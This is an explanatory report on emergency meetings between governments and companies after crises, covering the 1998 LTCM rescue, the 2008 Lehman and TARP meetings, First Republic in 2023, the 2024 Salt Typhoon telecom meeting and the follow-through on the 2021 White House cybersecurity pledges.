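# Emergency meetings between governments and industry after technology incidents, and what they produce

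## What is an emergency convening, and what can come out of one?

In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called banks and brokerage firms together over a collapsing hedge fund, and within days 14 of them put $3.6 billion into it (Fleming and Liu, *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*). In November 2024 two White House officials met with telephone executives about a Chinese spying campaign inside the companies' networks. The public result was a three-sentence press release, *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Executives* (White House, 2024).

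Both were emergency convenings, meetings that senior officials call at short notice with company executives because of an incident or a feared one. The 1998 meeting was about a feared incident, since the fund had not yet defaulted. Executives get little notice, but the government may wait before inviting them. The Wall Street Journal had reported the phone hacks in early October 2024, according to Nextgov's *White House convened telecom leaders as details of Chinese espionage hack unfold* (2024), about seven weeks before the White House meeting on 22 November.

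Governments and companies also meet in less urgent settings. A standing advisory council has fixed members and a regular schedule. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), for example, met on 14 November 2024, eight days before the emergency meeting at the White House. According to the committee's summary (NSTAC, 2025), Anne Neuberger, the White House cyber official who later co-hosted the emergency meeting, praised its 40-year record, and members had long-running studies to discuss, including one on cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. A routine summit is also scheduled in advance rather than called in response to a crisis. A commission of inquiry starts from an incident, but it examines past events to determine who was at fault, and takes months or years.

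Emergency meetings are not always easy to tell apart from summits. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a luncheon held that day as a government celebration of the technology, which sounds more like a summit. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", and on that basis the signing belongs with the emergency meetings.

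### Why governments call them

Governments call emergency meetings with companies mostly because the companies hold what the government needs. According to Nextgov, Salt Typhoon, the hacking group behind the 2024 intrusions, had broken into AT&T, Verizon, Lumen, T-Mobile and others, perhaps about 80 providers in all. The phone companies own the equipment and the logs that show where an intruder has been, and they employ most of the engineers who understand either. The New York Fed had a similar problem in 1998. Its president reminded Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (McDonough, 1998) that the Federal Reserve had no regulatory authority over hedge funds, so an invitation was one of the few tools it had.

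Legislation is also slow. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months later, in August 1990. That was a success by the usual standard, since DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, credit the spill with overcoming a long deadlock in Congress. Ministers can convene a meeting much faster. After riots in English cities in August 2011, the Home Secretary, Theresa May, told Parliament on 11 August that she would convene the social media companies, and the meeting took place two weeks later, on 25 August (Home Office, 2011).

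An official can use several tools at an emergency meeting. Information is the easiest to offer, and companies often want it. The White House held the 2024 meeting partly to share intelligence. Officials can also persuade, and a high-ranking host is more persuasive. Rugaber and colleagues report that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", a kind of commitment that courts do not enforce.

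Governments can also threaten to impose rules if companies do not act themselves. British ministers gave up this threat in 2011. They had suggested closing social networks during riots but dropped the idea, and according to The Independent's *Government backs away from plan to close social media sites during riots*, it did not come up in the hour-long meeting. The signers of the Accord kept a mild version of the threat by agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

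Financial support can take the form of loans, guarantees or contracts, although McDonough insisted that the 1998 rescue used no public money. Legal protection matters when competitors act together, because an agreement between them can break antitrust law and a frank admission can be used in a lawsuit. The law also limits how hard officials can informally pressure companies, a practice known as jawboning.

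### Five kinds of result

One meeting can leave more than one kind of result, and some take years to appear.

Immediate joint action is the easiest outcome to recognise. The companies act together during the crisis, as the 14 firms did when they paid, and anyone can tell soon afterwards whether they acted.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The Accord consists of such promises. Each company is to run internal controls, work with an outside auditor and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Officials can obtain promises like these quickly because no legislature has to vote on them, but companies can let them lapse quietly for much the same reason.

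Some meetings lead to a standing body, an organisation with staff, members and rules that keeps working afterwards. The usual example is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies in one sector exchange warnings about threats.

Binding rules are harder to get because executives cannot bind their competitors and most officials cannot legislate. A legislature or regulator has to make the rule later, and it may have intended to act anyway. A meeting can even make a rule less likely if legislators conclude that the companies now have the problem under control.

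The remaining outcome is symbolic, where the meeting signals concern but changes nothing that anyone can check. The Home Office called its 2011 meeting "constructive" and said the discussions had looked at how police and the networks could "build on the existing relationships and cooperation". It announced no promises by Facebook, Twitter or BlackBerry, so the public had nothing to hold anyone to, though perhaps there was little left to promise because the riots were over by then.

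### Five questions for a lasting outcome

A promise can sound firm and still commit nobody to anything. Five questions help to tell:

1. Who must act? The answer should be a named company or office. "Industry" is too vague.
2. By when?
3. What is the measure? Two people who disagree about the company should be able to agree on whether it has done the thing.
4. Who checks? It should be someone other than the party that made the promise.
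5. Is it still running, years later?

A result is a lasting outcome if all five questions have clear answers. The 2024 readout fails the first because it contains no promise. The Accord partly answers the fourth. It provides for an "independent external auditor", but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors. It is too early to answer the fifth, because the Accord was signed in September 2026.

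The questions only work together. A committee can meet for decades without outsiders being able to tell whether its advice changed anything, so survival alone is weak evidence that it works. The questions also don't suit every good result. A successful rescue is over in about a week, and the 1998 payment fails the fifth question only because the job was done. Joint action needs to be judged separately, by whether it stopped the damage.

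### Did the meeting cause it?

Even when companies improve after a meeting, it is often unclear whether the meeting contributed.

Companies come to these meetings with plans already made, and an executive who needs something to announce at the White House will look first at those. In 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a list of AI commitments there. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* reports that they may already have been following most of them. Rugaber and colleagues similarly observe that some of the Accord's steps are ones the companies already take in some form or had promised before. Restating a plan in public still has some value, because a public promise is more embarrassing to drop than a private plan. But the meeting should be credited only with the difference it made, and outsiders rarely know enough about the earlier plans to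 work that out.

Meetings also follow the worst incidents, which distorts comparisons in both directions. Incidents tend to fall after a very bad year whether or not anyone meets, so comparing the years before and after a meeting tends to overstate its effect. Comparing sectors can understate it, because governments summon executives from sectors in trouble, and those sectors may continue to look worse than the others even if the meeting helped.

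An incident that prompts an emergency meeting also prompts other responses. In December 2024, Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024) described a government coordination group that met daily to investigate Salt Typhoon and help the phone companies respond, while the Commerce Department considered action against those supporting China's cyber program. If the networks became safer afterwards, the daily group's work is at least as plausible a cause as the single meeting in November. The three-sentence press release covers only part of the government's response.

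Public records of these meetings are thin. Deccan Herald's *White House officials meet with telecom executives on suspected China hack* (2024) noted that the White House did not name the companies or executives who attended the November 2024 meeting. The White House also did not mention any disagreement, but West Hawaii Today's *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned* reported tensions over how to deal with the breach. It said the meeting was dominated by the worry that, in Senator Mark Warner's words, "the barn door is still wide open". On 4 August 2026, officials and technology companies met in Washington to review a draft framework for vetting the most capable AI models before release. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot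 hold companies to it.

The 1998 rescue is much better documented, because McDonough described it to Congress almost hour by hour eight days after the deal. He said that "no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone", but he hosted the talks, and a banker who took part might have described the Fed's role differently.

### Short windows, and reassurance without change

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem to the front of officials' attention. He described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the politics of the day, including the national mood. Major change needs all three to meet in a "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone uses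 them, and that because attention moves on so fast, a solution may have to exist before the crisis.

This makes repackaging easier to excuse, since a meeting held two weeks after an incident can adopt little that wasn't already drafted. The important question is whether the draft became an obligation.

Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea so that researchers could measure it. In 1997 he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come, that affects a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will matter. His *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, only some of which changed policy. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, reviewed the later research and report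 that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that accumulated experience does more. School shootings repeatedly dominate the agenda but seldom change policy. A new law after a disaster does not show that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programs.

Cyberattacks do not fit Birkland's definition well. Salt Typhoon had been active for about two years before the White House meeting. In a case like that, companies and officials may well know of the harm before the public does, and can then meet before there is much pressure for a law.

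Murray Edelman's *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) separates two interests that people have in a policy, one in resources and one in symbols suggesting that someone has suppressed a threat. Small, organised groups with precise information pursue resources, while large, unorganised publics often settle for symbols. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), Edelman argues that the legislation with the most publicity tends to be "most meaningless in its effects upon resource allocation".

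Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, added the conditions under which this happens. People are most eager for reassurance when a threat worries many of them and the facts are too ambiguous to check. Most serious technology incidents meet both conditions. Edelman also argued that a leader who looks resolute gains support whether the action succeeds or fails. He thought the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them, so officials did not have to be cynical for any of this to work.

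He also saw where the effect stops. Residents who ask for a traffic light know whether they got one. The five questions are meant to make a company's promise about as easy to judge as the residents' request.

Reassurance can be useful. In *Symbolic Policy*, Boussaguet and Faucher (2024) studied European governments during the Covid-19 crisis and the French response to the 2015 terrorist attacks, and found that symbolic acts can foster solidarity as well as help leaders claim legitimacy. Sometimes calm also helps solve the problem itself. McDonough said "a calming influence" was one of the things the New York Fed had set out to provide in 1998, which makes sense because frightened selling does much of the damage in a market panic. Calm is less help when intruders are still inside a phone network.

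## Can a meeting stop a crisis that is still running?

Observers can usually tell within days whether a financial rescue has worked. The April 2026 bank meeting over Anthropic's Mythos model can't be judged so quickly, because it concerned a feared danger. Bankers tried to halt a financial panic by agreement in 1998, twice in the autumn of 2008 and in March 2023, and two of the four attempts worked. All four depended on rival companies agreeing, which a good host can help with. They also depended on money, legal permission and a firm worth saving, and the host often had none of these.

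### Two days at the New York Fed

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) borrowed heavily to bet that unusual gaps between interest rates would narrow. After Russia stopped paying some of its debts in August 1998, the gaps widened around the world instead. The fund had lost over 90 percent of its capital by September, according to *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), written by GAO, Congress's audit office, to answer three senators. On Sunday 20 September, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund and learned that its positions were much larger than other traders imagined. If it defaulted, more than 75 trading partners would rush to close out their trades with it at once.

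Early on Tuesday Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms that knew most about the fund. He asked them to help avoid a chaotic collapse and left the method to them. UBS joined, and the four firms split into three working groups. Two studied whether the firms could take the fund's positions onto their own books, and decided by the afternoon that it wasn't feasible. The third outlined a plan for a consortium of creditors to put new money into the fund and take control of it. A wider group of 13 firms heard the plan that evening.

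The next morning, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer AIG and Goldman Sachs made a rival offer of $250 million for the fund's assets and gave LTCM about an hour to accept. McDonough suspended the consortium talks to give the offer a chance, telling an LTCM official that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush". LTCM replied that it could not sell without its investors' approval, which it had no way to get in an hour. The consortium talks resumed shortly after one o'clock and took another five hours.

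Eleven firms put in about $300 million each, Société Générale about $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers about $100 million each. In return, the 14 firms received 90 percent of the fund. Bear Stearns, which handled the fund's trades as its prime broker, and Crédit Agricole both refused to join. GAO gives no reason for either refusal.

The rescue worked. Six bankers moved into LTCM's offices to supervise an orderly reduction of its positions, and the consortium had its money back by December 1999, about halfway through a planned three-year investment. The meeting was not the only reason markets calmed, though, because the Federal Reserve also cut interest rates at the end of September 1998 and again in October.

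### Why each firm would rather the others paid

A simplified example with invented numbers helps explain why the firms needed a host despite their strong common interest in a rescue. Suppose that each of 14 firms loses $400 million if a fund collapses. Saving the fund costs $3.64 billion, or $260 million each if all the firms join, which leaves every firm $140 million better off. But a firm that stays out while the other 13 pay loses nothing. The others will probably go ahead without it, because their share rises only to $280 million.

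| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Cheaper than a collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $260 million | Yes |
| 13 | $280 million | Yes |
| 12 | $303 million | Yes |
| 11 | $331 million | Yes |
| 10 | $364 million | Yes |
| 9 | $404 million | No |

The rescue fails if more than four of the 14 firms refuse to join. Every firm would like to be one of the four that can safely stay out, but if too many hold out, all 14 lose $400 million. Economists call this a hold-out problem. The Vienna Initiative of 2009, in which western banks promised to keep their money in eastern Europe, dealt with a similar temptation.

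A neutral host who has seen the fund's books can change some of this. A firm that knows only its own trades may guess that a collapse would cost it $200 million, and so sensibly refuse to pay $260 million. When the host lays out the fund's whole position, the firm learns that it would actually lose $400 million. The host can also collect conditional promises, so that nobody pays unless enough others do. Firms may also accept an outsider's division of the bill when they would distrust a competitor's. In 1998, for example, Goldman Sachs helped plan the consortium while also belonging to the rival bid.

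Firms are still tempted to stay out even with better information, because once all 14 know the numbers, they also know that the fund can do without four of them. The host could insist that everyone must sign, but the firms may not believe it, since if one refused, the other 13 would still rather pay than see the fund collapse. The remaining pressure to join comes from embarrassment and the wish to stay on good terms with a regulator.

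That second motive was present in 1998. The Fed supervised three of the 14 firms, and at least ten had business applications, including mergers, that needed its approval then or later. GAO found no evidence of direct pressure beyond the invitation but thought a call from the Fed may have created indirect pressure. The pressure had limits, since Bear Stearns refused even though it also did business with the New York Fed as a dealer in government securities. McDonough described his part in the Buffett episode as "as close to the edge as any central banker should ever go".

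The example overstates the cost of joining, because the real firms bought a share in the fund and got their money back. It also leaves out everyone who wasn't in the room, including around 60 of the fund's trading partners, who paid nothing. McDonough said he worried less about the creditors' own losses than about investors who had never dealt with LTCM and the cost of borrowing for American businesses. The 14 firms had little reason to consider those wider effects, which is probably the best argument for having a public official at the meeting.

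The rescue led to studies and advice more than to rules. In April 1999, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of federal financial regulators, recommended more disclosure, better measurement of risk and more authority for regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*. GAO preferred to watch the lenders, reasoning that a hedge fund can't borrow too much if banks keep their standards. In January 2008, GAO's *Hedge Funds* credited regulators and firms with efforts to improve market discipline but called for continued attention to it.

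### The Lehman weekend

In September 2008 the New York Fed tried the method again for Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had paid into the 1998 rescue of LTCM. Six months earlier the Fed had lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, later said officials wanted Wall Street to treat LTCM, rather than Bear Stearns, as the model for Lehman.

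*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the official inquiry into Lehman's bankruptcy, describes a plan that Fed staff drafted on 10 September. The banks would get at most two hours' notice of the meeting, to prevent leaks. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, would tell the bankers that the government was willing to let Lehman fail. The Fed would set the most it was willing to lend but not tell the banks the figure.

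Twelve chief executives came to the New York Fed on the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, and Paulson told them, "Not one penny will come from the Government." McDonough had used nearly the same words in 1998, but he was describing a deal that was already done, while Paulson was bargaining. Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, thought most of the bankers probably recognised this as a bargaining position and were then surprised to find that there really was no money.

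The banks overcame the hold-out problem anyway. They worried about "financing a sweetheart deal for one of their competitors", but over the weekend they agreed to provide at least $20 billion so that Barclays, a British bank, could buy Lehman without its worst assets. The New York Fed also wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades. British rules required a shareholder vote before Barclays could do that, and the British regulator would not waive that requirement. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

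The meeting produced the money but still failed, because people in London had not given the consent the deal needed. Fed staff had listed foreign regulators' approval among the open issues on 10 September, and Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, told the British regulator about the meeting the next day. That left very little time to settle a question of British company law. The two sides' accounts of the weekend differ. The British regulator said its chairman warned Geithner on Saturday evening that such a deal "would raise significant issues", while Baxter said the New York Fed learned of the problem late on Sunday.

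The American officials' accounts of what they could have offered are also hard to reconcile. Geithner told Valukas that the government would have lent money to a willing buyer. Paulson said that it lacked the authority to inject capital. The staff plan raised no legal doubts about a Fed loan. The officials may have meant different kinds of help, but the bankers had to make their offer without knowing which kinds were available.

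### Nine banks accept public money

Paulson had already learned that asking banks to act can achieve little without offering money. In 2007 the Treasury urged Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to set up a pool of $75 billion or more to buy assets from struggling investment vehicles. Jester, Nason and Norton, three of the Treasury staff who worked on the rescue, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that the plan "never got off the ground", partly because the banks disagreed about prices. Paulson also privately pressed large banks to raise capital, but most resisted, partly because doing so would make them look weak.

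Congress approved the Treasury's $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 3 October 2008. The House had rejected an earlier version four days before, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent that day. On 13 October the heads of the biggest banks, who were already in Washington for International Monetary Fund meetings, went to the Treasury at 3 p.m., as American Banker's *Treasury Calls Meeting of Big Banks* reported. By the next day nine institutions had agreed to sell shares to the government. Citigroup and JPMorgan took $25 billion each and State Street took $2 billion, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*.

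In 1998 each firm had wanted the others to pay, whereas in 2008 each bank feared that investors would think it was in trouble if it alone took the money. If strong banks took capital at the same time, investors could not treat accepting it as a sign of trouble. A single meeting suits that problem well, and this one probably helped most by getting all nine banks to accept together.

The terms were generous. The government would collect a 5 percent dividend for five years, less than private investors would have charged, and 9 percent after that. Its shares carried no votes, and the banks could keep paying dividends to their existing shareholders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, would also temporarily guarantee the banks' senior debt. Jester and colleagues explain that the terms had to be attractive because the Treasury had no legal authority to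 force a bank to accept an investment.

Paulson was also ready to threaten any chief executive who disliked the offer. His talking points, obtained by the campaign group Judicial Watch and reported by Reuters, included the line "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". The Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Joint statement* (2008) called the program "voluntary". Both descriptions can be accurate in a narrow sense, since the Treasury could not compel a bank but regulators have their own powers to demand more capital. That distinction might have mattered little to a chief executive at the meeting.

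All nine banks survived the panic, although Merrill Lynch survived as part of Bank of America. Jester and colleagues judge that the program "largely achieved its mission" and earned taxpayers an overall profit. They helped design it, so they are not neutral, and the debt guarantee and the Fed's lending were operating at the same time. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which allowed for higher capital requirements, gave regulators new ways to wind down large financial firms and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a standing body that watches for risks across the system. The law was a response to the whole crisis, so it is hard to attribute to the afternoon meeting at the Treasury.

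### First Republic, March 2023

The fourth rescue seemed to work for about a month. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, customers of First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy clients, withdrew about $25 billion that day and about $40 billion the following Monday. Eleven large banks announced on 16 March that they would deposit $30 billion in First Republic. Cleary Gottlieb's *11 Banks Announce $30 Billion in Deposits Into First Republic Bank* (2023) lists the shares: $5 billion each from the four largest contributors, $2.5 billion each from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and $1 billion each from five others. The deposits were uninsured, so the banks risked losing money.

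It is less clear how much of this officials arranged. The OCC's *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC* (2023) welcomes the "show of support" in two sentences but doesn't mention who brought the banks together. Officials could offer public approval, and the Fed was already lending to First Republic. They could also cut off much of that lending by downgrading the bank, but the threat was of little use while they were trying to keep it open.

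Withdrawals from First Republic slowed and then stabilised by 24 March, according to an internal review by the FDIC, which was also the bank's main federal supervisor. A month later the bank disclosed that it had lost over $100 billion in deposits during the first quarter. Customers then took out more than $10 billion in three days. On 28 April regulators downgraded the bank, so it could no longer borrow from the Fed's main emergency facility. California's regulator closed it on 1 May, and the FDIC recorded a loss of $15.6 billion.

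The $30 billion was the wrong kind of help for First Republic. Deposits provide cash, but the bank has to repay them, so they don't cover losses. First Republic had made many long-term mortgages at low rates, and by its own estimate the market value of its equity had fallen from $16.7 billion in March 2022 to $6.9 billion in December. Its managers calculated that a further two-point rise in interest rates would more than wipe out the rest. In 1998 the creditors had put in capital and taken control of the fund, but the 11 banks did neither. The FDIC found that by late April First Republic had not carried out any major part of its recovery plan.

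The depositors also faced a version of the hold-out problem. Each did best by leaving before the others, and unlike LTCM's creditors, they were not meeting with one another. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026) reports that depositors with substantial uninsured funds were far more likely to run than insured retail customers. First Republic lost 36 percent of its deposits during the run, and would have lost nearly 54 percent without the banks' money, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. The rescue may still have helped other banks by slowing the panic for a few weeks, but nobody can observe how the panic would have gone without it.

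The main follow-up was a review of supervision, in which the FDIC concluded that its examiners had rated First Republic too generously on its ability to meet withdrawals. It listed possible changes to its examination procedures to study further and revised the duties of an internal committee that coordinates oversight of large banks.

### Moral hazard and "Regulation by Deal"

People who expect a rescue may take bigger risks, which economists call moral hazard. Some in the financial industry told GAO that the LTCM meeting would have this effect even though the Fed spent nothing, because large institutions would now expect it to step in. GAO accepted that the Fed had probably affected the outcome and called the long-term effects unknown. McDonough replied that the fund's owners had "taken a severe hit", and Fed officials said they would have let LTCM fail if the talks had broken down. Alan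 Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, defended the meeting in testimony that CBS News' *Greenspan Backs Fund Rescue* quotes, saying that a seizure of markets could have damaged "the economies of many nations, including our own".

The Lehman weekend gives the critics some support. According to Cox, many of the bankers expected public money, and the Bear Stearns loan gave them an obvious reason to expect it. They still put up $20 billion, so any such expectation did not stop them from bargaining in earnest. Baxter denied that officials had sacrificed Lehman to teach Wall Street a lesson, and Paulson told the examiner that economic stability mattered more than moral hazard.

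In "Regulation by Deal", a 2009 article, the law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring argued that officials, many of them former investment bankers, had handled the crisis by improvising a series of deals, using contracts to avoid some legal constraints and caring little about consistency. They thought the officials had stretched the law but never truly broken it. Eric Posner, who reproduced their abstract in *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, was less reassured. He and Adrian Vermeule thought the executive branch and the Fed had exploited "black and gray holes" in the law.

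*The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016) describes how the government can use deals to avoid constraints on its power. An agency that writes a rule must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. A government that takes property must pay for it, and shareholders have rights that protect them from oppression. Deals can also let officials choose winners and losers. The Lehman sale failed because of a protection of this kind, the right of Barclays' shareholders to vote on the deal, which looked like an obstacle in New York but a sensible safeguard in London.

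Unequal treatment is the hardest part of the critique to answer. Within six months the government helped a buyer take over Bear Stearns, let Lehman go bankrupt and rescued AIG. Paulson said AIG owned sound insurance companies that the Fed could lend against, while Lehman had no hard assets. That may be right, but the government had not published a rule in advance for deciding which companies to rescue.

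The officials have the better argument on speed. Jester and colleagues say that the Treasury could not have held even trial auctions for mortgage assets before December 2008, and markets were collapsing in October. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring largely accept this for emergencies, and call the crisis deals "necessary regulatory arbitrage". They worry more about deals becoming an ordinary way to govern, and suggest transparency, some delay, and equal treatment for firms in similar positions. Delay does not help during a bank run, but officials can often be transparent and treat similar firms equally, especially once the panic has passed. They were not always transparent even then. In November 2009, more than a year after the Treasury meeting, the Federal Reserve set the terms on which the largest remaining banks could repay their TARP money in guidance that it kept from the public, according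 to *Exiting TARP* (2011), a report by the program's inspector general, SIGTARP.

Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Fed, conceded part of the critics' point the day after Lehman failed. American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* quotes him telling colleagues in a meeting that the best answer to moral hazard is a structure, built before the crisis, that makes clear when and on what terms the government will intervene. Dodd-Frank supplied some of that structure in 2010, but nearly 13 years later 11 banks were still improvising a rescue for First Republic in the middle of a run.

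## What became of the pledges made at the White House cyber meetings of 2021 and 2022?

The promises companies made at the White House on 25 August 2021 ran for up to five years, and the longest fell due in August 2026. They are harder to check than a bank rescue because most of the evidence would have to come from the companies.

The August 2021 meeting was only loosely an emergency. Tucker (2021) reported the date five weeks ahead, on 21 July, in *Biden to meet with private sector in August on cybersecurity issues*. But the meeting followed several serious attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in late 2020, Russian state hackers stole data from federal agencies. A group that the administration linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange email software, affecting tens of thousands of systems. Criminals then attacked Colonial Pipeline, causing a fuel shortage, and JBS,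 the world's largest meat processor. Fortune (2021) listed the heads of Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the executives who attended.

The long notice gave companies time to prepare announcements. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the administration had asked them for concrete commitments. Around May, Anne Neuberger of the National Security Council phoned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to request one. So for Microsoft, at least, most of the bargaining was over before President Biden told the executives they had the power and responsibility to "raise the bar on cybersecurity".

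### The main pledges

The White House published the commitments in a fact sheet on the day of the meeting. These are the largest, along with a project the government took on through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards.

| Pledge | Deadline | Measure | Delivery by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: invest $10 billion in cybersecurity | August 2026 | Dollars, with no starting level | Repeated in 2022; spending unconfirmed |
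| Microsoft: invest $20 billion in security by design and security products | August 2026 | Dollars, with no starting level | Unverified |
| Microsoft: $150 million in technical services for federal, state and local governments | "Immediately" | Dollars | Consultants worked in many federal agencies; total value unconfirmed |
| IBM: train 150,000 people | August 2024, later the end of 2024 | People trained | More than 119,500; final total unconfirmed |
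| Apple: security programme for its suppliers | None | None | Unverified |
| Amazon: free security training for the public and free login devices for cloud customers | None | Whether people can get them | Unverified |
| NIST: framework for securing the technology supply chain | None | A finished framework | Unverified |

The companies and NIST may well have kept the unverified pledges. A named company or agency made each pledge, and more than half of the pledges have a date. But the White House did not name anyone to check them, and it did not ask the companies to report back by a set date.

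The wording of some pledges was also open to dispute. The White House said that Amazon would offer a free device for secure logins to all Amazon Web Services account holders, while MSPoweruser reported that only some cloud customers would get one, starting in October. Apple promised to "drive the mass adoption" of safer logins, security training and other measures among its suppliers, including more than 9,000 in the United States, but did not say how many suppliers would count as mass adoption.

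Some of the smaller pledges were more precise. Code.org, an education charity, promised to teach security to over 3 million students in 35,000 classrooms within three years. The insurer Resilience said it would refuse cover to customers below a minimum standard of security, which could change behaviour without further help from officials. Whatcom Community College in Washington State announced that it had already become a national centre for cybersecurity education, which was hardly a commitment.

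### Old money and new money

MeriTalk, which covers government technology, pointed out at the time that the White House had not made clear how much of the promised spending was new. Microsoft already spent $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, according to MSPoweruser, so it would have spent about $5 billion of the $20 billion it pledged over five years anyway. The pledge therefore added at most $15 billion, and probably less, since Microsoft probably already expected its security budget to grow. Thurrott nevertheless credited the meeting with the whole increase in its headline, *Microsoft CEO Meets with Biden, Agrees to Quadruple Cybersecurity Spending*.

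Google's $10 billion pledge raises the same difficulty. Its stated purpose, to "strengthen cybersecurity", is broad enough to include protecting Google's own products. In 2022, Google's *Shared success in building a safer open source community* put the share for outside foundations that look after open-source security at $100 million, or 1 percent of the total. The rest may also have been useful, since billions of people rely on Google's products. But neither company published a starting level, so even a full record of their spending would not show how much the meeting added.

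IBM promised to train a number of people rather than spend a sum of money, which makes its pledge easier to judge. In a later update, the White House said that IBM had trained more than 119,500 people, about 80 percent of its target. That figure counts learners and does not show how many of them found work in security, where Biden had complained of a shortage of workers. The update gave the deadline as the end of 2024, about four months after the original three years ended. IBM had also promised cybersecurity centres at more than 20 historically Black colleges and universities, and EdScoop reported that it had reached 20 in 2022.

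IBM made a similar pledge in the European Union, to train 25,000 people, and there it agreed to report its progress every six months. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, put the total at 7,960 at the end of 2024, just under a third of the target.

Training targets can also fail to serve their purpose. Google promised to help 100,000 Americans earn certificates, but it described the courses as covering fields like IT support and data analytics, so it could have met the target without producing any security specialists. Microsoft aimed to help 250,000 people into security work by 2025. According to the White House update, Microsoft's programme supported 379 community colleges and gave 2,378 students about $1.2 million in scholarships, or roughly $495 each. The update gives no total for people trained or hired toward the 250,000.

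### Microsoft's "White House Offer"

Microsoft's smaller pledge, $150 million in technical services, has the best-documented consequences. ProPublica interviewed eight former employees who had worked on it and found that it made federal agencies safer and also much more dependent on Microsoft.

Microsoft was already facing criticism over the price of its security tools. Many federal employees had a cheaper bundle of its software, G3, but the advanced security tools, including some that might have alerted agencies to the SolarWinds intruders, came only with a more expensive bundle, G5. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a "profit center". Smith answered that Microsoft designed everything except its philanthropy to earn a return. The company soon offered agencies a free year of one investigation tool, but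 fewer of them took it than Microsoft had hoped.

When Neuberger called, the administration wanted Microsoft to go further by including the advanced tools in the licences the government already had and delivering its products with the safest settings switched on. An executive told ProPublica that the company would not consider giving the tools away permanently. Smith's team worked out a compromise, which employees called the White House Offer. Agencies could use the G5 security features free for up to a year, and Microsoft would send consultants to install them at no charge.

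After the free period, an agency had to pay for G5 or give up the new tools. G5's retail price was nearly 60 percent higher than G3's. Suppose, for illustration, that G3 costs $100 per employee per year and G5 costs $160. The free year saves an agency $60 per employee, but keeping G5 for the next three years costs an extra $180 per employee. If the agency cancels other suppliers' security products that cost $40 per employee per year, the extra cost over those three years falls to $60. Microsoft's salespeople made a similar case, telling agencies that rival products were now redundant. Whether taxpayers lost money therefore depends on what each agency cancelled and what price it negotiated.

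The consultants mattered as much as the discount. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, explained that agencies often leave free software unused because installing it and retraining staff is so much trouble. Microsoft's consultants did that work at desks inside the agencies. Leaving Microsoft would then have meant repeating the work with another product. Three former sales employees said that a Microsoft vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would become paying G5 users. Salespeople also expected the upgrades to lead agencies to buy more of Microsoft's cloud services.

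Former salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, paid for G5 when it renewed in 2022 or 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did the same. He now works for Trellix, a competitor that says it lost federal business because of the offer, so he has a reason to view it unfavorably. Most of the other former employees spoke anonymously.

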